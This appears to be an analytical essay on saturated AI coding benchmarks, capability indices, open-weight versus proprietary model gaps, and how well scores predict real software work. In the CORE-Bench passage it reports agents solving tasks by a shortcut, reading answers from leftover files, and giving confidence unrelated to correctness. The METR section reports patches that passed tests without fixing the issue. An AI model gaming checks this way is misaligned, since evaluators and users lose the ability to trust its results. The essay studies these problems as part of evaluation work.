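On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Kimi K3 scored 97.5%. The gap is only 1.9 points, but Kimi K3 failed 16 of the 642 tasks, four times as many as the 4 that Opus 5 failed. For someone who has to find and repair the failures, that ratio matters more than the gap. The same 1.9-point rise from 50% would remove only 4% of the failures.

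The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap only between 98.4% and 98.5%, and even overlapping intervals don't mean that the gap is luck. If the systems had no failures in common, Opus 5 solved 16 tasks that Kimi K3 failed and failed 4 that Kimi K3 solved. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. Any shared failures would make the split more lopsided and strengthen the evidence for a real difference.

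The ratio of Kimi K3's failures to Opus 5's is much less certain. Kimi K3 failed 15 tasks in one harness and 26 in another, so the ratio could be more than six. The repair of the benchmark may also have favoured Opus 5, because Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by studying the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They were therefore less likely to notice a task that wrongly rejected only Kimi K3's solutions. There is no evidence of a real difference between Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which failed 6 tasks.

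Log-odds make gains at different levels easier to compare. If *p* is the success rate, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

| Score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 97.5% | 39 | 3.7 |
| 99.4% | 160 | 5.1 |

The step from 97.5% to 99.4% multiplies the odds of success by about four, as does the step from 50% to 80%. Rises from 90% to 96% and from 20% to 40% both multiply the odds by about 2.7. Comparing gains this way makes sense if a better system improves its odds by roughly the same factor on every task.

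Log-odds are misleading if the highest achievable score on a benchmark is below 100%. The rise on SWE-bench Verified from 74.9% to 80.9% multiplied the odds of success by 1.4. But if the systems failed all 82 faulty tasks, their odds of success on the sound tasks rose by a factor of 3.3.

Log-odds also become unstable when there are few failures. If Opus 5 had failed one task instead of four, its odds would have been four times as high, and with no failures they would have been infinite. Even for Opus 5 and Kimi K3, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.4 to 12. Above 99%, the safest approach is to count the failures and read the failed tasks.

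### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

Dan and colleagues give four reasons to keep using V2:

- Its saturation is a finding in itself, because the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of correctly graded tasks of this kind.
- Many people use smaller, cheaper or open-weight models, and V2 still separates those.
- Evaluators can compare cost, speed and harnesses without faulty tasks distorting the results.
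- Developers of coding agents can use it as a regression test. If a new version of an agent fails a task that all recent systems solve, something has probably broken.

The benchmark also has a Hard split of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. A task became a candidate if at least two of five model families failed it across runs. Expert reviewers removed three of the 54 candidates.

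The name "Hard" suggests that these tasks are harder for everyone, but the results don't bear that out. Subtracting the Hard results from the full results gives each system's score on the other 591 tasks:

| System | Hard split | Other 591 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59% | 98% |

The Hard tasks are only slightly harder than the rest for Sonnet 5 and Terra, but far harder for Gemini. Gemini beats Sonnet 5 on the full benchmark but trails it by 29 points on the Hard split. One likely cause is the selection method, since choosing tasks that particular models fail lowers those models' scores most. Engineers also edited 39 of the 51 instructions after the selection, so some tasks may have qualified because their original instructions left something out. The split helps find weaknesses that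 a 95% average hides, but it doesn't separate the top four systems, which solved 45 to 50 of the 51 tasks.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, give the most detailed account of what evaluators can learn once scores are near the maximum. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must run the code and report particular results. After one agent reached a near-perfect score, they examined records of the strongest agents' attempts and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter these problems.

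The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. The top agent solved all of them and several others solved 38, so the benchmark was still saturated. To check whether the agents had merely adapted to its subject areas, Nadgir and colleagues built another 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on these. The scores are encouraging, but with only 19 tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

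Agents with equal scores could differ in cost and in which tasks they solved. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 97.4% of the v1.1 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The harness could also have a large effect on the score. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% in the CORE-Agent harness. A benchmark can therefore be saturated for one system while another system using the same model still fails many of the tasks.

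Nadgir and colleagues also asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, so a user couldn't have relied on it to decide which results to check.

Finally, the researchers tested whether a high-scoring agent also helps people. Five of them made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, 25 with an agent and 25 without. The attempts without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of those attempts hit the three-hour limit. But the sample was small, and the researchers couldn't verify whether the reproduced results were correct.

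### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

When a benchmark saturates, evaluators move to a harder one, and scores on the two are not directly comparable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, linking them through models tested on several of them. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, Epoch can infer how much harder the second is. It can then compare a model tested only on the first with a model tested only on the second.

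The approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out in full, resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Under this formula, the log-odds of success are α(*C* − *D*), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

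A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well but saturates sooner. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECI to 130 and GPT-5's to 150, so only differences between ECI values are meaningful.

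A score near 0% or 100% gives only a rough estimate of a model's capability, because models with a wide range of capabilities could get that score. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A score of 50% would place a model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% would place it only within 4. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

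Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for the newly released Claude Fable 5.2, with the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's, at 169. GPT-6 Astra probably gained three points because Epoch re-estimates the whole index when new results arrive, so values from different dates may not be comparable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

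One of the index's strong assumptions is that a single number can describe a model's ability. Lee also reports separate values for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164, although GPT-6 Astra leads overall. Someone choosing a coding model should give more weight to the software engineering value.

The formula also assumes that a sufficiently capable model would approach 100% on every benchmark. Faulty tasks can make that impossible, and the formula then counts the missing points as a lack of capability. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores or optimise their models for particular benchmarks. It runs its own evaluations and collects independent results to reduce the effect of selective reporting, but optimising for particular benchmarks can still inflate a model's ECI.

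### How much of a steep rise is general ability

While scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have reached a plateau, the top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. That increase multiplied the odds of success by 13. Some of it could come from fitting to the benchmark rather than from better programming. Fitting can happen without training on the answers, because, as Nadgir and colleagues point out, developers who work against a fixed benchmark adjust their prompts, time limits and error handling in response to the failures they see.

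The ECI gives a rough idea of how much a score should rise from general progress. Epoch AI finds that the best model's ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 9 points in eight months. A 9-point gain would lift a score of 23.3% to about 68% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but to only 39% on one with WeirdML's slope.

The actual rise was larger than both, but fitting is only one possible reason. Coding ability may have improved faster than general ability, SWE-Bench Pro may be steeper than ARC-AGI, or developers may have used better harnesses and higher reasoning effort.

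A better test is whether a lead carries over to a benchmark that other people built. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro to Claude Fable 5 and gives 58.6% for GPT-5.5, so Fable 5's odds of success were 2.9 times as high. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports 65.5% for Fable 5 and 40.8% for GPT-5.5 on APEX-SWE, a separate coding benchmark. The odds ratio there is 2.8, nearly the same, although it should have shrunk if Fable 5's advantage had come mainly from fitting to SWE-Bench Pro.

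Most of that lead therefore probably reflects real coding ability. However, the APEX-SWE scores have margins of error of about 6 points, and training for coding benchmarks in general could raise both results. The comparison also covers only the last part of the eight-month rise.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A model can score near 100% and still behave unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

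The strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. Kelly and colleagues estimate this from the six answers to each question. For each question, they calculate the fraction of possible sets of four answers that contain no error, then multiply the four fractions to get the family's result. If five of a question's six answers are right, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no error, so the fraction is one-third. A single wrong answer among the family's 24 therefore lowers its result from 100% to 33%.

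The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure. Small differences between models also became large ones:

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If errors were random, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), and Opus 5.5 only 23%. The real figures are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it answered inconsistently.

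These percentages don't carry over to coding, because misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly in their trials. The coding results do set limits on how consistently a system can solve the same tasks over repeated attempts. Opus 5's 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 comes from one attempt per task. Over five attempts, it would solve 99.4% of the tasks every time if its failures always fell on the same four tasks, but 96.9% if every task had the same small risk of failure.

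The range is much wider for a weaker system. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2% on V2, so it could solve anywhere from 50% to 87% of the tasks five times out of five. A team that plans to use it without reviewing its work would need repeated runs to find the actual share. The team would also need to vary the wording of the instructions, since neither limit accounts for changes in wording.

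## Comparing proprietary and open-weight models

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, comes within 2 points of the best proprietary model on one coding benchmark and scores less than half as much as the leaders on others. A company wondering whether K3 could replace a proprietary model would reach opposite conclusions from different rows of this table:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Proprietary model | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
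|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 97.5% | Claude Opus 5: 99.4% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Hard split | 88.2% | Claude Opus 5: 98.0% | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | Claude Fable 5.1: 91.4% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | Claude Fable 5.1: 55.8% | 34.3 | 4.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | Claude Opus 5.5: 54.6% | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | Claude Opus 5.5: 45.5% | 27.8 | 3.9 |

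The last column divides the proprietary model's odds of success by K3's, so that gaps near 98% can be compared with gaps near 50%. FrontierCode's ratios are approximate because its figures are rubric scores. K3 looks much closer to the proprietary models on the older versions of Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode than on the newer ones.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out after K3, so part of each gap comes from a few months of general progress. But K3 shows the same pattern against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also announced in July. Sol leads K3 by half a point on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 15.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. The pattern also doesn't depend on comparing K3 with different models in different rows. Fable 5.1 has a score in all six rows, and its odds ratio relative to K3 rises from 1.3 on FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.2 on FrontierCode 2.0.

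DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, has an even more uneven record. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that it is within 0.9 points of the top of the DeepSWE v1.1 leaderboard. On their ExpertCrowd-SWE benchmark, it scored 32.5%, about half of Opus 5.5's 67.3%, and earned full credit in 3.0% of its runs, compared with 26.6% for Opus 5.5. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 72% could be as large as 4.2 points. The real gap on DeepSWE could therefore be several points, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the gap of about 35 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

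DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still does better than Opus 5.5 on at least one ExpertCrowd-SWE task, which involves cancelling jobs in Asynq, a library for running work in the background. DeepSeek's model averaged 75.6% on it, while Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs.

### Which models lost ground on FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition lists both FrontierCode scores for eight models:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score kept |
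|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 (trained from Kimi K3) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

The two open-weight models lost the most, but the proprietary models from xAI, Google and Meta also lost 40% to 48% of their scores. The biggest gap is between the top two models and the rest. Similarly, on Terminal-Bench, the proprietary Grok 4.6 scored about the same as K3 on version 2.1 (88.4% to 88.3%) and slightly below it on version 4 (20.3% to 21.5%).

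Much of the apparent gap between proprietary and open-weight models comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead over all other developers. K3 trails Muse Wonder by 6.6 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 8.6 points on FrontierCode 2.0. In an unpaired comparison, neither gap is clearly larger than chance could produce.

### Testing the explanations

The gap on SWE-Bench Pro V2 is small because scores are close to the maximum, which leaves few points to separate the models. Opus 5's odds of success there are about four times K3's, and the ratio between Opus 5.5 and K3 on FrontierCode 2.0 is similar, so the two results are compatible.

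Bunching may also explain the Terminal-Bench 2.1 result if a few of its tasks are faulty. If the highest reachable score were 93% instead of 100%, Fable 5.1's odds of success would be 3.0 times K3's instead of 1.4 times. Bunching doesn't explain the FrontierCode 1.1 result, because both models scored near the middle of the scale. The highest reachable score would have to be about 59% to raise the odds ratio there from 1.5 to 3.9.

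Harder tasks can also widen a gap in points by moving scores towards the middle of the scale, but FrontierCode's scores were already there. If the extra difficulty of version 2.0 had cut both models' odds by the same factor, K3 would have dropped from 44% to about 35%, but it dropped to 18%. The prediction is also about 35% if each new task is treated as a longer list of requirements, all of which a solution must meet, so that a model that scored *p* before would now score *p*^1.3. The exponent was chosen to fit Opus 5.5's two scores. Chance is unlikely to explain K3's shortfall, because the odds ratio changed by more than two standard errors even on pessimistic assumptions. Either the new tasks need something that K3 is especially bad at, or its score on the old ones overstated its ability.

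How benchmark builders select hard tasks could also affect the comparison. If Cognition had tried out candidate tasks on SWE-2 and kept the ones it failed, both SWE-2 and its close relative K3 would look worse than they are. That wouldn't explain why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Wonder fell so far. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the selection is probably biased against Opus 5.5, in which case its 35-point lead over DeepSeek's model is an underestimate.

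K3's older scores would be flattering if its developers had aimed their training at the older benchmarks. There is some reason to suspect open-weight developers of this in general. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than proprietary ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. Developers also choose which results to publish. On the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

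Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, ranks between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, according to its developer, Z.ai. An outside evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was less favourable. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is four months older than Opus 4.7. Both assessments could be right, because CAISI's also covers subjects other than coding.

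If K3's training was aimed at older benchmarks, K3 should also do worse on new tasks that are no harder than the old ones. None of the comparisons above can test this, because Terminal-Bench 4 and FrontierCode 2.0 are both newer and harder than the versions they replaced.

Weak inference of unstated intent may lower K3's score on FrontierCode 2.0, which puts more emphasis on thoroughness criteria. K3 solves nearly everything on V2, where the instructions state almost every requirement. But K3 is at least as far behind on Terminal-Bench 4, which Cognition itself describes as having very full specifications, so this weakness can't be the main reason for the 34-point gap there.

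The remaining possible explanation for the gap is unequal harnesses. On V2, the choice of harness changed K3's score by at most 1.7 points, although longer and harder tasks might be more sensitive to it. ExpertCrowd-SWE is more concerning because its three lowest-scoring models (Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6) are also the three that used the platform's generic tools. The other four had tools modelled on their own developers' designs. On DeepSWE, where every model gets the same single command-line tool, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash almost ties with the leaders. Both results are consistent with a harness effect, but it would have to account for most of a 35-point difference, far more than the harness usually contributes. Vrdoljak and colleagues are planning a rerun with one shared tool, which should show how much of the gap is due to tools.

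A controlled experiment on FrontierCode 2.0 could separate several of these explanations. Evaluators would run K3 and Opus 5.5 in the same harness, first with the original instructions and then with instructions that state every thoroughness criterion. If the gap shrank with the original instructions, tools were responsible. If it shrank only with the complete instructions, K3 is weak at inferring unstated criteria. To test for training aimed at older benchmarks, Cognition could write new, private tasks on which Opus 5.5 scores the same 54.6% as on version 1.1. K3 should then score about 44%, and a much lower score would suggest that its results on the public tasks overstated its ability.

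### What further training did for Kimi K3

Cognition trained K3 into SWE-2 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, minus a penalty proportional to the attempt's cost. Each effort level had its own penalty so that a single training run could improve all the levels together.

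| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

Cognition also builds and runs FrontierCode, so its training tasks may resemble the benchmark's even if it kept the two separate. The gains on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, which other organisations built, are nearly as large, so the improvement is unlikely to be specific to FrontierCode, though these figures come from Cognition's announcement. The gain also carried over to FrontierCode 2.0, which is newer than SWE-2.

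Even so, SWE-2 closed more than half of K3's gap to Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 1.1 but less than a quarter of the gap on FrontierCode 2.0. Judged only by the older benchmarks in September, SWE-2 would have seemed level with Fable 5.1. It was 0.9 points behind on FrontierCode 1.1 and ahead on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it scored less than half as much on Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3% to 55.8%).

Cognition sells SWE-2 through its product Devin, so a proprietary service can be built on an open-weight model. For buyers who can afford to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, K3's published score is therefore a starting point that further training can raise.

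### Measuring the lag in months

Several analysts estimate how long ago a proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score, instead of comparing scores on the same day. A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points, and it depends less on where a benchmark's scores cluster.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best proprietary model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

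Other estimates use different tasks. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and other cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

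| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best available on each day | 4 months on average, or 6 with a stricter match |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months when its weights came out, 3 months on December 3 |

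Estimates of the lag differ partly because analysts measure it at different times. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in its period, so its figure includes this growth. The same average for K3.1 Pro's first month would be about 79 days.

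Analysts also differ in how strictly they match models. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores and recomputes every model's score on its capabilities index, the ECI. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a proprietary one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had 153.5, so K2.6 could count as having caught up although its estimated capability was lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The four-month figure is generous to open-weight models, since the average gap of 8 ECI points also equals about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

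The measured lag also depends on the choice of tasks. CAISI included two benchmarks with held-out tasks, one of them its own software engineering benchmark, PortBench, and found the longest lag in the table. This fits the suspicion that public benchmarks make open-weight models look better than they are, though CAISI's mix of subjects also differs from Epoch AI's in other ways.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity are fairly consistent. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But CAISI warns that its estimate for K3 is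 especially uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reaches a more optimistic conclusion using a different measure. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and tests each era's models on benchmarks from that era. In each new era, open-weight models matched the era's first proprietary model in half the time it had taken in the previous era. Three eras allow only two such comparisons, which is weak evidence of a trend. The first model of an era is also a fixed target, while the best proprietary models keep improving. Open-weight models could therefore match it sooner each time and still remain just as far behind the current best.

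Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Averages also hide differences between countries. In Raschka's comparison, the leading US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Cognition also says that Western open models have more room for improvement on FrontierCode 2.0.

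None of these lags can be used to estimate the lag on demanding coding work. On FrontierCode 1.1, K3 scores between GPT-5.5 (43.0%) and Opus 4.8 (46.5%), both released in the three months before it. That agrees well with the 95 days Raschka gives for K3 on the general index. Finding the lag on FrontierCode 2.0 would require running older proprietary models on it to identify the earliest one that reaches K3's score of 17.7%. If that model came out in 2025, K3 would be much more than three months behind on this kind of work.

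A short lag can also mean a substantial difference in capability. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that proprietary models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means proprietary models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can.

### Cost per success

Open-weight models often have low prices per token, but customers pay for every token an attempt uses, even if the attempt fails. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, K3 is cheaper per success than Opus 5 if a K3 attempt costs less than 98% as much as an Opus 5 attempt. If FrontierCode 2.0's scores are treated as success rates, a K3 attempt has to cost less than 39% as much as an Opus 5.5 attempt for K3 to be cheaper per success. Neither figure includes the time people spend finding and discarding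 failures, which makes a low success rate more expensive.

Cognition compares scores on FrontierCode 2.0 with the average cost of an attempt at list prices. It names Opus 5.5 at the expensive end and Luna, Haiku and Sol at the cheap end as the best value, meaning that no other model is both cheaper and better. All four are proprietary. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it on cost. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

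SWE-2 scored almost the same as Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and cost 64% less. For work at that level, a model built on open weights can be the better buy.

### Refusals, fallbacks and unreleased models

A proprietary model's score may partly reflect another model's answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the older Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged requests in Claude Code, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8.

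The testing company Vals AI published scores for both choices. Fable 5 scored 75.1% overall with the fallback and 74.9% with refusals counted as failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.2% to 55.6% and its rank from second to 94th. Programming tasks can also trigger the classifiers. The fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%, so a fallback score listed for Fable 5 would be Opus 4.8's. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches, which similar classifiers might also flag.

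Customers get the fallbacks and refusals along with the model, so the score that includes them is the right one for choosing a product. A researcher who wants to know how far open-weight models trail in ability needs the score on the tasks the named model answered itself, though those tasks may not be a fair sample of the benchmark.

Fable 5 was also a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Raschka and Epoch AI both caution that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, which estimates of the lag leave out. Open-weight models are therefore probably further behind the best existing model than any figure in the table indicates. This makes no difference to buyers, since the private models aren't for sale.

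Evaluators can run an open-weight model on their own machines without showing the tasks to its developer. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their requests for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified evaluations on the model rather than hand over its private questions. Downloaded weights also remain available for others to repeat a measurement later, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after evaluators had begun testing it.

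### Open-weight models in altered form

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that public weights let K3 spread far beyond Moonshot's own computers. But the model may not behave exactly the same on another host as it did on the leaderboard. Epoch AI's data lists the same model separately for different services, such as "Kimi K2.5" and "Kimi K2.5 (Fireworks)".

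One common alteration is quantization, which rounds each parameter so that it can be stored with fewer bits. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. That gives hosts a strong reason to quantize, but the rounding can introduce errors. Developers can reduce the damage by training a model with the rounding in place, as Cognition did for SWE-2. Hosts may also limit how much text the model can take in or how long it can reason, or use different settings for choosing the next word.

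Cloutier and colleagues dealt with this by running each open-weight model on the software and hardware in use at its release, with the settings its developer recommended. This makes the comparison fairer to the models, but a customer's host may run the same model differently.

A customer can check whether a host has changed a model by running a benchmark with a known result. K3 scored 97.5% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 with mini-swe-agent at maximum effort. With the same harness, effort and time limit, two runs of an unaltered model should rarely differ by more than about 2 points, so a score of 93% would be a reason to ask the host what it had changed. A score near 97.5% would be less conclusive, because a small loss of ability could matter on harder work without showing up on tasks that K3 nearly always solves.

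## Checking benchmark scores against real software work

A customer who confirms that a hosted copy of Kimi K3 matches its published 97.5% still doesn't know how much of their own company's programming the model could do. In practice, a change also has to pass review and leave the code in a state that the next change can build on. Researchers have compared benchmark results with both requirements, though often with few reviewers or with models that are now more than a year old.

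### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. METR told them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write any, so the review was a little easier than a real one.

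Maintainers can be strict about human-written code too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had once merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with mergeable patches on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If *M* is the average unadjusted merge rate, then *M*/0.68 − *M* = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, which makes *M* about 23%. This implies an average test score of about 58% and an adjusted merge rate of about 33%, so roughly 42% of the passing patches fell short of the human standard. METR's summary gives this share as roughly half.

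The adjustment is less certain than METR's error bars indicate, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact, although it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%. The share of passing patches that fall short would rise from 27% at the lower end of that interval to 50% at the upper end. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

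The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether their larger gaps reflect stricter project standards or stricter reviewers.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which makes them false passes. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these faults varied by model. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more patches merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and were rejected only for quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

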